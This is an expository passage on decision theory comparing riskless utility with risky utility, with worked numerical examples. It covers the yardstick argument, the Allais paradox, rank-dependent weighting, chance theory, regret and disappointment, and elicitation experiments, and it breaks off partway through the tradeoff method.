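If Ana's α is 2, Lyon's risky utility is 0.52, and she refuses the toss for any α above about 1.8. If *g* has this form, we can work out α from one lottery that she finds exactly as good as a sure option, and then convert her whole riskless scale into a risky one.

### The yardstick

In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) reach the same two shapes without asking people how strong their preferences are. In their thought experiment, a person has money and some amount of a second good, the yardstick, which is an ideal good that satisfies two conditions.

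The first is about sure options. The person ranks combinations of money *m* and an amount *y* of the yardstick by *f*(*m*) + *y*. If she would give up at most two units of the yardstick to go from $100 to $200, then *f*(200) is two more than *f*(100). The example of Ana's days of leave used this method.

The second condition, yardstick neutrality, requires that her choice between two money lotteries not depend on how much of the yardstick she has, provided she has the same amount either way.

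If she also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, her risky utility must rank sure combinations in the same order as *f*(*m*) + *y*, so it must be *g*(*f*(*m*) + *y*) for some increasing *g*. Giving her more of the yardstick adds the same amount to *f*(*m*) + *y* for every sum of money. By neutrality, this cannot change her choices among money lotteries, so *g* must be linear or exponential.

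This argument depends mainly on neutrality, because once the yardstick simply adds to *f*, saying that its level does not affect her choices is almost the same as saying that her attitude to risk in *f* is constant. Alaoui and Penta argue that a yardstick has to be neutral, since otherwise her preferences among money lotteries would depend on something the usual description of those lotteries leaves out. That is a good reason to look for a neutral good, but it does not show that one exists.

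### Same sure choices, different certainty equivalents

Economists measure the risk aversion of *u* at *m* by −*u*″(*m*)/*u*′(*m*), where *u*′ is the slope of *u* and *u*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For a small gamble with an average gain of zero, the amount someone would pay to avoid it is roughly half its variance times this number. Since *u* = *g*(*f*), the rules of differentiation give

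*u*′ = *g*′(*f*) × *f*′ and *u*″ = *g*″(*f*) × (*f*′)² + *g*′(*f*) × *f*″.

For the two permitted shapes, −*g*″/*g*′ is always α. Dividing the second expression by the first and changing the sign therefore gives Alaoui and Penta's formula:

risk aversion of *u* = α × *f*′ + risk aversion of *f*.

The last term, −*f*″/*f*′, measures how fast extra money loses its value. The other term is α, the person's attitude to risk in *f*, multiplied by *f*′ because a dollar at risk matters only as much as it changes *f*. Dyer and Sarin had already derived this equation in 1981, with an α that may vary with *f*.

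Suppose Carla and Dan both have *f*(*m*) = ln *m*, so for each of them, going from $100 to $200 is as big an improvement as going from $200 to $400. They make the same choices among sure amounts and accept the same trades between money and the yardstick. Each is then offered an even chance of $100 or $400.

Carla has α = 0, so her risky utility is also ln *m*. The average of ln 100 and ln 400 is ln 200, so her certainty equivalent is $200. Dan has α = 1, so his risky utility is 1 − e^(−ln *m*), which equals 1 − 1/*m*. The two outcomes have utilities of 0.99 and 0.9975. Their average is 0.99375, which is the utility of $160, so his certainty equivalent is $160. If they could have $180 instead of the lottery, Carla would gamble and Dan would take the money. For someone with α = −1, the risky utility is *m* − 1 and the certainty equivalent is $250, the average payoff, even though extra money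 loses value for this person as quickly as it does for Carla and Dan.

Since *f*′ and the risk aversion of *f* are both 1/*m*, the formula gives a risk aversion of (1 + α)/*m*. At $200 this is 0.005 for Carla and 0.01 for Dan. Carla would pay about 25 cents to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $10, and Dan would pay about 50 cents.

The size of α depends on the unit of *f*. If we doubled every value of *f*, we would have to halve α to predict the same choices. So we can say that Dan is more averse to risk in *f* than Carla only if one unit of *f* means the same for both. It does here, because they make the same trades with the yardstick.

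The formula also rules out some combinations of attitudes. Dyer and Sarin point out that if Bell and Raiffa are right, nobody can have a constant risk aversion over money and a different, nonzero constant rate at which extra money loses value. If extra money loses value at a constant rate, *f*′ falls as the person gets richer, so α × *f*′ cannot stay constant unless α is zero.

A similar correction matters when riskless utilities add up over time. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to someone this year, 0.9 next year and 0.81 in two years. A coin toss between getting it this year and getting it in two years is worth 0.905 on average, slightly more than getting it next year for sure. If α is zero, she must prefer the toss, and the same holds for any constant discount rate. Alaoui and Penta say this conflicts with a substantial body of experimental evidence. If α is 2, she prefers the sure prize next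 year, and her choices among sure plans don't change.

### What could serve as a yardstick

Dan's choices among money lotteries don't by themselves show that he has an α of 1, because someone with a riskless utility of 1 − 1/*m* and an α of zero would make the same choices. Alaoui and Penta prove that adding a yardstick neither allows new risky utilities for money nor rules any out, so money lotteries alone can never show that α is not zero.

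Dietrich tries to get around this by assuming that there are arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad situations. Since 1 − 1/*m* never reaches 1, it cannot be the riskless utility of someone for whom more money can make things arbitrarily good. Given a constant attitude to risk, Dan's riskless utility must then be ln *m*, up to the choice of zero and unit. But this inference depends on Dan's utility for sums far larger than anyone has offered him, and two curves could fit every lottery he has faced even if only one of them levels off.

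An actual yardstick would be more convincing. Alaoui and Penta think a profit-maximising firm has an obvious one in its own currency. A dollar of profit is always worth a dollar to the firm, so *f*(*m*) = *m*, and all its risk aversion must come from α. One could object that a large loss may bankrupt the firm or make it harder to borrow, so not every dollar is worth the same to it.

Finding a yardstick for a person is harder. The value Ana places on days of leave may not simply add to the value she places on money. Dyer and Sarin raise the same problem for measuring strength of preference by what people are willing to pay. Leave also fails the second condition if a long holiday makes her more willing to gamble with her money.

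Alaoui and Penta suggest using gifts to strangers as a yardstick. The amount of the good is the share of a large anonymous group who each receive a token. Because the recipients are anonymous, a person has no reason to favor one over another, so each gift might add the same value. But she may care less about further gifts once half the group has a token. And if she does not care about the strangers at all, she will not trade any money for the gifts.

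Two yardsticks might also disagree. Suppose we record Ben's leave as *a* and his health as a score *b*, and his risky utility is

e^*b* × (ln *m* + *a*).

When Ben's health is fixed, his utilities for money and leave add up, and his choices among money lotteries do not depend on his leave. Measuring money against leave gives a riskless utility of ln *m* and an α of zero. When his leave is fixed at zero, his risky utility for sums above $1 is e^*b* × ln *m*, which is the exponential of ln(ln *m*) + *b*. Health therefore passes both tests too, but measuring money against it gives a riskless utility of ln(ln *m*) and an α of −1. The step from $100 to $200 equals the step from $200 to $400 on the first measure but is larger on the second. Ben's choices among money lotteries are the same in both cases, yet he is risk-neutral relative to the first measure and risk-seeking relative to the second.

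Alaoui and Penta prove that if at least one good is a suitable stand-in for the ideal yardstick, then every good that passes their tests gives the same *f*, apart from its zero and unit. But their proof assumes that the candidate goods are additive with one another as well as with money. Leave and health are not additive with each other, because better health makes each day of leave worth more to Ben. An experimenter could discover this by letting him trade one for the other. Nobody can test directly whether a suitable good exists, because the definition of "suitable" refers to the ideal yardstick.

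### An attitude to risk or a correction to *f*

Ben's α of −1 may compensate for a poorly chosen value scale rather than describe a liking for risk. The same problem can arise with judged strengths of preference, because if someone misjudges her own midpoint, the error will end up in *g*.

Some philosophers and economists would say this of every *g* that is not linear. According to Dietrich, John Harsanyi held that properly scaled risky utility is welfare, and that risk aversion is only a by-product of welfare that rises more and more slowly. John Broome has defended a similar view, called Bernoulli's hypothesis. On their view, if Dan's certainty equivalent is $160, then $160 is his true midpoint between $100 and $400, and his trades with the yardstick were misleading.

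The shape of *g* gives some evidence on this. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers, found that an exponential relation between the two utilities fitted better than a linear one. A constant attitude to risk would produce an exponential relation, but a systematic error in the judged strengths could also bend the curve.

Finding the same α for different kinds of outcome would be better evidence. Dyer and Sarin conjecture that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for all of them, at least while she is acting in the same role. Someone choosing a car may be able to answer lottery questions about its cost but not about its appearance. If the conjecture is right, and we measure both riskless scales in the same unit, we can work out α from her answers about cost and use it for appearance. If α only corrected errors in the cost scale,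 we would have no reason to expect it to work for appearance too.

Alaoui and Penta apply the idea to a rich Formula 1 driver who buys insurance but takes great risks on the track. If each extra dollar is worth nearly the same to him, his buying insurance implies that α is positive, meaning that he dislikes risk. Each further championship point must then be worth enough more to him than the last to outweigh that dislike. This explanation is possible, but so far it only fits his behaviour after the fact, because we have inferred the value of the points from the risks he takes for them. To test it, someone would have to measure that value from sure trade-offs and then use it to predict the risks he takes on the track.

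### Whether only *u* matters

One can also refuse to split *u* at all. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote, in a passage that Wakker quotes, that risky utilities are "not in any sense to be interpreted as some intrinsic amount of good". He called cardinal utility under certainty meaningless. Friedman held a similar view after the war. To predict Dan's choices among money lotteries, we need only 1 − 1/*m*, whether we call its curvature a dislike of risk or a declining value of money. Dyer and Sarin accept that ranking lotteries doesn't require the distinction.

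This position is consistent, but it lets us carry only the ranking of outcomes from sure choices to risky ones. Anyone who fits a cardinal scale to sure choices and then averages it over a lottery has assumed that *g* is linear. Alaoui and Penta point out that economists have often done this with firms. They treated *u* as only a representation of choices under risk, yet concluded that a firm must be risk neutral because it wants more profit. Some then counted this conclusion against expected utility, including Menahem Yaari, whose alternative theory puts the attitude to risk into the weighting of probabilities. But a firm can prefer more profit to less in every sure choice, maximise expected utility, and still buy insurance at a price above its expected losses.

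## Theories in which risk changes the weights or the outcomes

A curve *g* can explain why Ana refuses the coin toss, provided that she maximises the average of some utility. In 1952 Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utility can explain, whatever its shape. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the original amounts in millions of French francs. The options are easiest to compare if one ball, drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls, decides what each of them pays:

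| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

People first choose between A, which gives 100 million for certain, and B, which gives a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between C, an 11% chance of 100 million, and D, a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a certain fortune, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

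To see that no utility fits, set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 100 million at 1, and call the utility of 500 million *U*. Someone who maximises expected utility chooses A over B only if

1 > 0.1*U* + 0.89,

so *U* must be less than 1.1. She chooses D over C only if 0.1*U* is more than 0.11, so *U* must be more than 1.1. Correcting the utilities with *g* cannot help, because it would only replace *U* with another number.

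A and B pay the same on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven balls, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Independence and Savage's sure-thing principle therefore require anyone who chooses A over B to choose C over D. Mongin argues that Allais thought a rational but very prudent person could break this rule, and wasn't simply predicting that people would. Economists came to treat his example mainly as an empirical refutation only decades later.

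Some theories explain the choices by changing the weights on the outcomes, and others give sure outcomes a separate utility. One can also keep expected utility and deny that the zeros in the table are all the same outcome. These explanations have different consequences for a utility fitted to sure options.

### One utility with weighted probabilities

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes Bob, who would rather have $50 than a coin toss between $100 and nothing. He would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain his preference only with a utility function that flattens as the money increases. If utility is supposed to measure how much Bob wants the money, that function is wrong because it implies that he wants the second $50 less than the first.

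In Buchak's own theory, a person starts from the worst outcome of a lottery and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. If a lottery gives *x*₂ with probability *p* and a worse outcome *x*₁ otherwise, its value is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)].

The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and Bob values money linearly, the coin toss is worth only $25 to him.

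This kind of probability weighting can also explain Ana's refusal. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the toss between Rome and home is worth 0.25 to her, so she keeps Lyon, which is worth 0.3. The number fitted to her sure choices is still right, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would measure it incorrectly. She finds Lyon exactly as good as a lottery that gives Rome with probability 0.55, since 0.55² is about 0.3, so their method would put Lyon at 0.55. Anyone who knows *r* can correct the error by squaring 0.55.

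With more than two outcomes, each step up from the worst outcome gets a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. One of Buchak's lotteries pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. It pays at least $1 more than the minimum with probability ½, and a further $2 with probability ¼. Someone with linear utility and *r*(*p*) = *p*² values the lottery at 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38, although it pays $2 on average.

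Weighting the steps guarantees that a lottery is never worth less than its worst outcome. Weighting the probability of each outcome separately would be simpler, but it doesn't guarantee this. For example, if we squared both probabilities in an even chance of $100 or $101, the lottery would be worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101, or about $50, even though it pays at least $100.

Economists had developed such theories, which they call rank-dependent, in the 1980s. John Quiggin's 1982 theory applies the weights to stated probabilities, and Buchak extends it to a person's own degrees of belief. In Yaari's 1987 theory, utility is linear in money, so the weights alone explain why people avoid risk. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used such weights in the 1992 version of their prospect theory, which evaluates outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Giving too much weight to small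 probabilities can lead the same person to buy a lottery ticket and insure a house, so explaining both choices does not require the wavy utility curve that Friedman and Savage drew.

In Allais's choices, suppose that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *U* is 2. A is worth 1. B gives a 99% chance of at least 100 million and a 10% chance of rising from there to 500 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. This person chooses A over B and D over C, as she would for any *U* between 1.21 and 2.99. Going from a 99% to a 100% chance of 100 million adds 0.0199, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Buchak shows that Allais's choices require the first difference to be larger than the second.

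A result that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 gives another reason to prefer weights to curvature. He proved that if a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, whatever her wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, which hardly anyone would do. With weights, she can refuse the small bet and still accept a large one. If *r*(½) is 0.47 and utility is linear, the small bet is worth −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −$1.30, so she refuses it. An even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,200 is worth −1,000 + 0.47 × 2,200 = $34, so she accepts it.

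Buchak also argues that choosing this way is rational. A person has to decide how much of a guaranteed minimum to give up for a chance of something better, and *r* represents that decision. It is not settled by how much the person wants each outcome and how likely each outcome is. Expected utility requires everyone to have *r*(*p*) = *p*, and Buchak sees no more reason for this than for requiring everyone to have the same desires.

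The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the most widely discussed objection to such theories concerns consistency over time. Suppose the person who chose A over B faces the same choice in two stages. If the ball drawn is numbered 12–100, she gets 100 million. If it is numbered 1–11, she can choose between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Before the draw, she plans to take the certain money, because that plan amounts to A. But if a ball numbered 1–11 is drawn, the certain money is worth 1 and the lottery is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will want to gamble instead.

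If she stuck to her plan, she would be letting a risk that is already over affect her choice. According to the encyclopedia, the economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who departs from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides the consequences of her choices. This is a serious objection to the claim that her attitude to risk is rational, but it doesn't show that anyone has mismeasured how much she wants the money or how much Ana wants Lyon.

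If weights are the whole explanation, a utility fitted to sure options remains valid under risk, and we only have to replace the probabilities with weights before averaging. But Buchak allows *u* to have any shape, and her theory doesn't guarantee that it equals a utility measured without lotteries. Ana might have both a curved *g* and a curved *r*. To find out whether she does, experimenters have to remove the effect of the weights from her choices among lotteries and compare what remains with her riskless utility.

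### A separate utility for sure outcomes

A person might also treat certainty as different in kind from risk, however small the risk. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) develops this idea from models by Peter Fishburn (1980) and Ulrich Schmidt (1998). A sure outcome *x* is worth *v*(*x*), and any lottery with more than one possible outcome is worth the probability-weighted average of a different utility, *u*. This goes further than Dyer and Sarin's theory, which also has two utilities but uses the risky one for every option whenever a lottery is among them. Here, Ana still uses *v* to value Lyon for certain when she compares it with the coin toss.

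In their example, a person has $10,000 in the bank, *v*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 10,000) − ln(10,000), and *u* is 0.95 times *v*. The amounts are $1 million and $5 million instead of Allais's 100 million and 500 million francs. The sure million is worth 4.62 and the risky alternative 4.49, so she takes the million. In the other choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.59 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.48. If she had valued the sure million by *u* as well, it would have been worth 4.38, and she would have taken the chance of $5 million both times.

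There can be sensible reasons for such a jump. Someone can spend a sure payment at once, but with a lottery they may have to wait for the result or sign a contract covering each outcome. A jump would also explain why, in several experiments, far fewer people violated expected utility when the sure option became slightly risky. However, Kahneman and Tversky found a similar reversal in 1979 between pairs of options that were all risky. These models cannot explain that reversal, because they keep expected utility for choices among lotteries.

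A worse problem is that they can lead a person to choose an option over one that dominates it, meaning one that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any sum and a better chance of reaching some sums. Suppose the person in the example can have $1 million for sure or toss a coin for $1 million or $1.6 million. The sure million is worth 4.62 to her. On the scale of *u*, the two prizes of the toss are worth 4.38 and 4.83, which average 4.61. She therefore refuses the toss, although it can't leave her with less than a million and might give her $600,000 more.

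Someone who enjoys gambling can make the opposite mistake. Diecidue and colleagues describe people in casinos who bet the same amount on odd and even at roulette. If they bet $1 on each, they break even on 36 of the 37 numbers and lose $2 on zero. Suppose *v*(*x*) = *x* and the pleasure of gambling adds 1, so *u*(*x*) = *x* + 1. The pair of bets is then worth 1 − 2/37, or about 0.95, while not betting is worth 0.

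Diecidue and colleagues prove that such violations are unavoidable unless *v* and *u* are the same. A lottery that gives something better than *x* with a tiny probability, and *x* otherwise, dominates *x*, so it must be worth more than *v*(*x*). As the probability of the better outcome shrinks, the lottery's value approaches *u*(*x*), so *u*(*x*) cannot be less than *v*(*x*). The same argument with a tiny chance of something worse shows that *u*(*x*) cannot be more than *v*(*x*). Only the best and worst outcomes need separate treatment. The result also holds for most theories that weight probabilities.

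In a choice as simple as the one between the million and the toss, people would probably notice that the toss dominates and take it. A model can allow for this by letting obvious dominance override the utilities, but preferences may then form a cycle. Someone might prefer the sure million to some other lottery, that lottery to the toss, and the toss to the sure million. Bleichrodt and Schmidt (2002) developed a model of this kind. Schmidt and Zank (2022) write in *Chance theory* that the cycles this model predicts run in the opposite direction to those observed in experiments.

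Whether a utility fitted to sure options still works under risk depends on how *v* and *u* differ. Suppose Ana's *u* is 0 for home, 0.3 for Lyon and 1 for Rome, and certainty adds 0.25 to each, so that *v* is 0.25, 0.55 and 1.25. Lyon is still three tenths of the way from home to Rome, so the scale fitted to her sure choices correctly predicts her choices among lotteries. It can go wrong only when she compares a lottery with a sure option. She would choose Lyon, worth 0.55, over a coin toss between home and Rome, worth 0.5, although the fitted scale ranks the toss higher. We can't detect the extra 0.25 from her choices among sure options, because it is added to all of them.

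Measuring both utilities requires some comparisons without a sure option. Ana would find a 50% chance of Lyon, with home otherwise, exactly as good as a 15% chance of Rome, with home otherwise. Half of *u*(Lyon) is therefore 0.15, so *u*(Lyon) is 0.3. She would also find Lyon for certain exactly as good as a 55% chance of Rome, so *v*(Lyon) is 0.55. The standard method gives only *v*(Lyon), because it always uses a sure option.

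If certainty adds more to some outcomes than to others, the sure-option scale may misplace Lyon even for choices among lotteries. In the worst case, *v* and *u* rank the outcomes in different orders. Diecidue and colleagues cite a study by Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto (2002) in which participants preferred death to severely impaired health after a stroke. When each of these outcomes had a probability of 25%, with full recovery otherwise, they preferred to risk the impaired health. If that result holds up, even the ranking of outcomes recovered from choices among sure options can be wrong under risk.

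### Chance theory

Schmidt and Zank keep two utilities but avoid dominated choices by applying both of them to every lottery. In their example, someone must book a hotel for a trip to the Galápagos Islands before she knows whether she will get a bonus. She can count on her fixed salary when she books, so she chooses the hotel that the salary will pay for. More generally, the lowest outcome of a lottery is certain, and only the amounts above it are left to chance. If a lottery pays *y* and, with probability *p*, a further *c*, its value is

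*v*(*y*) + *p* × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(0) = 0. If there are several possible increments, each adds its own utility multiplied by its probability.

This handles the coin toss between $1 million and $1.6 million. The toss is worth *v*($1 million) plus half of *u*($600,000), which is more than the sure million. But dominance could still fail in another way. If a lottery pays nothing or $100 and we raise the lower payment to $10, the increment falls from $100 to $90. The person gains *v*(10) − *v*(0) and loses *p* × [*u*(100) − *u*(90)]. To make sure that an improvement never lowers the value of a lottery, Schmidt and Zank require that

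*v*(*y* + ε) − *v*(*y*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*c* − ε)

for every lowest outcome *y*, every increment *c* and every positive ε up to *c*. In other words, an extra dollar for certain must always add at least as much as an extra dollar in an increment, before we multiply by its probability.

Allais's choices are compatible with this condition. Suppose *v* starts at zero and rises by 1.2 for every 100 million francs, an increment of 100 million is worth 1, and an increment of 500 million is worth 2. A is then worth 1.2 and B is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.09, so A is preferred to B. C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.2, so D is preferred to C. The theory can also explain why someone refuses Rabin's small bets without implying that she refuses the attractive large ones.

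A drawback of chance theory is that it doesn't allow anyone to prefer a lottery to its average payoff, a restriction economists call weak risk aversion. Compare $50 for sure with an even chance of $100 or nothing. The toss adds half of *u*(100) to the value of having nothing. By the condition above, the first and second $50 of the increment are each worth at most *v*(50) − *v*(0), so half of *u*(100) is also at most that much. The sure $50 is therefore at least as good as the toss, and the same is true of every lottery and its average payoff. This rules out knowingly paying more for a lottery ticket than its average payoff. Schmidt and Zank think the restriction is reasonable when people have to make plans before they learn the result, but admit that it may be too restrictive otherwise.

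The condition also restricts *v*. If a person's wealth can be any amount, the value of an extra sure dollar can never fall below the highest value of an extra dollar in an increment. A logarithmic *v* violates this because its slope falls towards zero as wealth grows.

A utility fitted to sure amounts of money is therefore correct for the lowest outcome of a lottery and usually too high for the rest. The condition implies that *u*(*c*) is at most *v*(*y* + *c*) − *v*(*y*), so averaging *v* over all the outcomes gives an upper limit on what the lottery is worth. This average is exact for every lottery only if the person maximises expected money, which is the only case where chance theory and expected utility agree. To get a closer estimate, we would need to measure *u* from choices among lotteries. Chance theory doesn't apply to Ana's trips because it relies on subtracting one outcome from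 another, and no prize could be added to Lyon to make Rome.

### Describing the outcomes differently

Someone who chooses B and draws ball 11 ends up with nothing after refusing a certain 100 million francs. Someone who chooses D and draws ball 11 also gets nothing, but she was likely to get nothing anyway. One can therefore defend expected utility by treating B's zero as a worse outcome than D's, "nothing with regret". B and D then have different outcomes on ball 11, so expected utility no longer requires someone who chooses A to choose C.

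We can work out how bad the regret has to be. Let "nothing with regret" have utility −*R*, while ordinary nothing stays at 0. Choosing A over B now requires

1 > 0.1*U* + 0.89 − 0.01*R*,

so *R* must be more than 10*U* − 11. If *U* is 1.2, the regret only has to be worse than missing out on 100 million francs. If *U* is 2, it has to be more than nine times as bad as that. Regret is thus a more plausible explanation for people who would gain little from the extra 400 million. A riskless measurement of *U* would tell us who they are.

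The obvious objection is that relabelling outcomes in this way could explain away any violation of expected utility. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with such flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Tversky wrote in 1975 that the theory becomes empty without constraints on how to interpret outcomes. If we can relabel the outcomes after every apparent violation, no choice counts as evidence against the theory, and we can no longer use it to criticise anyone's choices.

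*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) discusses three limits that philosophers have proposed on when to treat two outcomes as different. John Broome distinguishes them only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. To apply this to Allais's choices, we would have to decide whether it is rational to be more bothered by getting nothing when one has refused a fortune. James Dreier replies that a reason that could justify a person's choice may not be her own reason, and he distinguishes the outcomes only if she does prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit asks whether the outcomes differ in some property that she wants or wants to avoid.

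Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's test is the best of these, but it is hard to apply. If a person tells us that she avoided B for fear of regret, we still can't conclude that she sees the two zeros as different outcomes, or tell how much worse one of them is. No sure option gives her "nothing with regret", just as none gives her a car won by a fair toss, so her choices among sure options cannot reveal the difference.

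They also object that the usual redescription is incomplete. If someone chooses A and draws ball 5, she may regret missing 500 million, and this regret belongs in the table too. They therefore compute the regret in each case as the difference between the utility she got and the utility she could have got from the other option with the same ball:

| Choice | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
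| A instead of B | *U* − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B instead of A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C instead of D | *U* − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D instead of C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The regrets from A and C are identical, as are those from B and D. Someone who minimizes her largest possible regret will therefore choose A and C if *U* is more than 1 but less than 2, and B and D if it is more than 2. More elaborate theories of regret also fail to yield Allais's choices if they compare the options ball by ball. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 theory yields them only if a separate draw decides each option.

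Disappointment is more promising, because it depends on what else the chosen lottery could have paid. In a theory of David Bell's from 1988, which Baccelli and Mongin simplify, the value of an outcome *x* is

*u*(*x*) − *d*(average payoff of the lottery − *x*),

where *d* measures the disappointment. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so getting nothing is a bigger disappointment after B. Baccelli and Mongin say that a very cautious person who compares only the worst outcomes will choose A and D. That seems to be a mistake, since C pays only 11 million on average and its worst outcome is therefore less disappointing than D's. Averaging can give the right result, however. Suppose *U* is 2, shortfalls of up to 50 million don't matter, and a shortfall of 139 million costs 10. B is then worth 0.2 + 0.89 − 0.1 = 0.99, just less than A, while D is still worth 0.2 and C 0.11.

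But this theory gives up the sure-thing principle for monetary outcomes, because changing what B pays on balls 12–100 changes how much it hurts to get nothing on ball 11. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither regret nor disappointment can explain Allais's choices while preserving the principle. Defenders of redescription can answer that the principle was always about complete outcomes, including feelings. The principle does hold for complete outcomes, but only because B and D no longer share an outcome on ball 11, so it does not apply to the case.

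Some philosophers think the approach is worth developing anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson (2017) in which the value of getting nothing can depend on whether a different choice would have guaranteed something. Wolfgang Schwarz also prefers to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. He mentions that Richard Pettigrew recast Buchak's theory in this way in 2015, but Schwarz allows that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, criticise Bradley's use of redefined outcomes.

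Either approach can explain why Ana refuses the coin toss. On Buchak's formula, Rome is worth 1 to her and its 50% chance gets a weight of 0.25. On the alternative, the chance keeps its ordinary probability of 0.5, but Rome is worth only 0.5 to her if she wins it in this toss. Both descriptions value the toss at 0.25, so we cannot tell from her refusal which is right. They differ on whether she would enjoy Rome less for having won it.

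If she would, the utility fitted to her sure choices is correct for Rome when she simply chooses it, but wrong for Rome as an outcome of the toss. A formula such as Bell's can correct for this. Because a sure outcome never falls short of its own average, choices without risk can be used to measure *u*, and lotteries are needed only to measure *d*. Without such a formula, the outcomes of every new lottery could have their own utilities, and no number of choices among sure options would help predict her choices among lotteries.

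## Experiments comparing judged strength of preference with risky choice

An experimenter can test whether utilities for sure options hold under risk by measuring a person's utilities in two ways. The person first judges which changes between sure outcomes are bigger improvements, then chooses among lotteries. The experimenter derives a utility curve from each set of answers and checks whether the two curves agree.

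With sums of money, the experimenter can adjust the amounts until Ana's answers balance, then check whether her certainty equivalent for a coin toss lies at the midpoint of her riskless scale, as it did in Dyer and Sarin's oranges example. If it lies lower, Ana may have two different utilities, or she may have only one and treat the coin's even chance as less than one half.

Early studies mostly found that utilities from gambles differed from utilities from judged strengths of preference. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (Barron, von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1984) reported this difference in Fischer's 1977 data on outcomes with several attributes. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* found that most of the 253 farmers it studied were intrinsically risk seeking, meaning that they accepted more risk than their judged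 strengths of preference implied.

Researchers usually calculated the risky utility curve by assuming expected utility. If people don't maximise expected utility, that curve is wrong, and the gap between it and the riskless curve may only reflect the error. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville noticed a sign of this in 1983, when they found that different ways of measuring risky utility gave results that differed from each other about as much as risky utility differed from riskless utility. McCord and de Neufville (1984) and Roman Krzysztofowicz and John Koch (1989) therefore suggested replacing expected utility instead of looking for a curve that turns one utility into the other.

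### Two answers about the same lottery

An experimenter has two ways to find the point where a sure sum and a lottery are equally good. She can adjust the sure sum, which gives the certainty equivalent, or adjust the lottery's probability, which gives the probability equivalent. Under expected utility, both methods must produce the same utility curve.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by using a person's first answer in a later question. Suppose she finds $80 for sure exactly as good as a coin toss between $200 and nothing. The experimenter then offers her $80 for sure and asks what chance of $200 would be exactly as good. She should say 50%. If she says 60%, $80 has a utility of 0.5 according to her first answer and 0.6 according to her second.

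Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of the questions, and found serious inconsistencies in every one. Probability weighting can't explain these inconsistencies. If someone treats a probability of one half as 0.4, and $80 has 0.4 times the utility of $200 for her, she will value $80 and a 50% chance of $200 equally in both questions. Random mistakes can also bias the answers, but not in the pattern that Hershey and Schoemaker found.

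They attribute the pattern to a shift in the reference point. When the $80 stays fixed and only the probability changes, a person may start to think of the $80 as already hers. The lottery then looks like a chance to win another $120 or lose $80, and she demands better odds before she risks the loss. They also considered anchoring, regret and three other possible causes, none of which could produce the whole pattern alone.

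### The tradeoff method

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a way to measure risky utility that works even if people weight probabilities. They ask participants how large an improvement in one outcome of a gamble makes up for a fixed loss in the other, then repeat the question from a higher starting point.

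Suppose one lottery pays 5,000 francs with probability 1/3 and 2,000 francs otherwise. Another pays *t*₁ with probability 1/3 and only 1,000 francs otherwise. The experimenter adjusts *t*₁ until the person finds the two lotteries equally good. If *w* is the weight she gives to the probability of 1/3, then

*w* × *u*(*t*₁) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(1,000) = *w* × *u*(5,000) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(2,000),

which we can rearrange as

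*w* × [*u*(*t*₁) − *u*(5,000)] = (1 − *w*) × [*u*(2,000) − *u*(1,000)].

Next, the experimenter replaces the 5,000 francs with *t*₁ and looks for a larger sum, *t*₂, that again makes the lotteries equally good. The right-hand side of the equation stays the same, so

*w* × [*u*(*t*₂) − *u*(*t*₁)] = *w* × [*u*(*t*₁) − *u*(5,000)].

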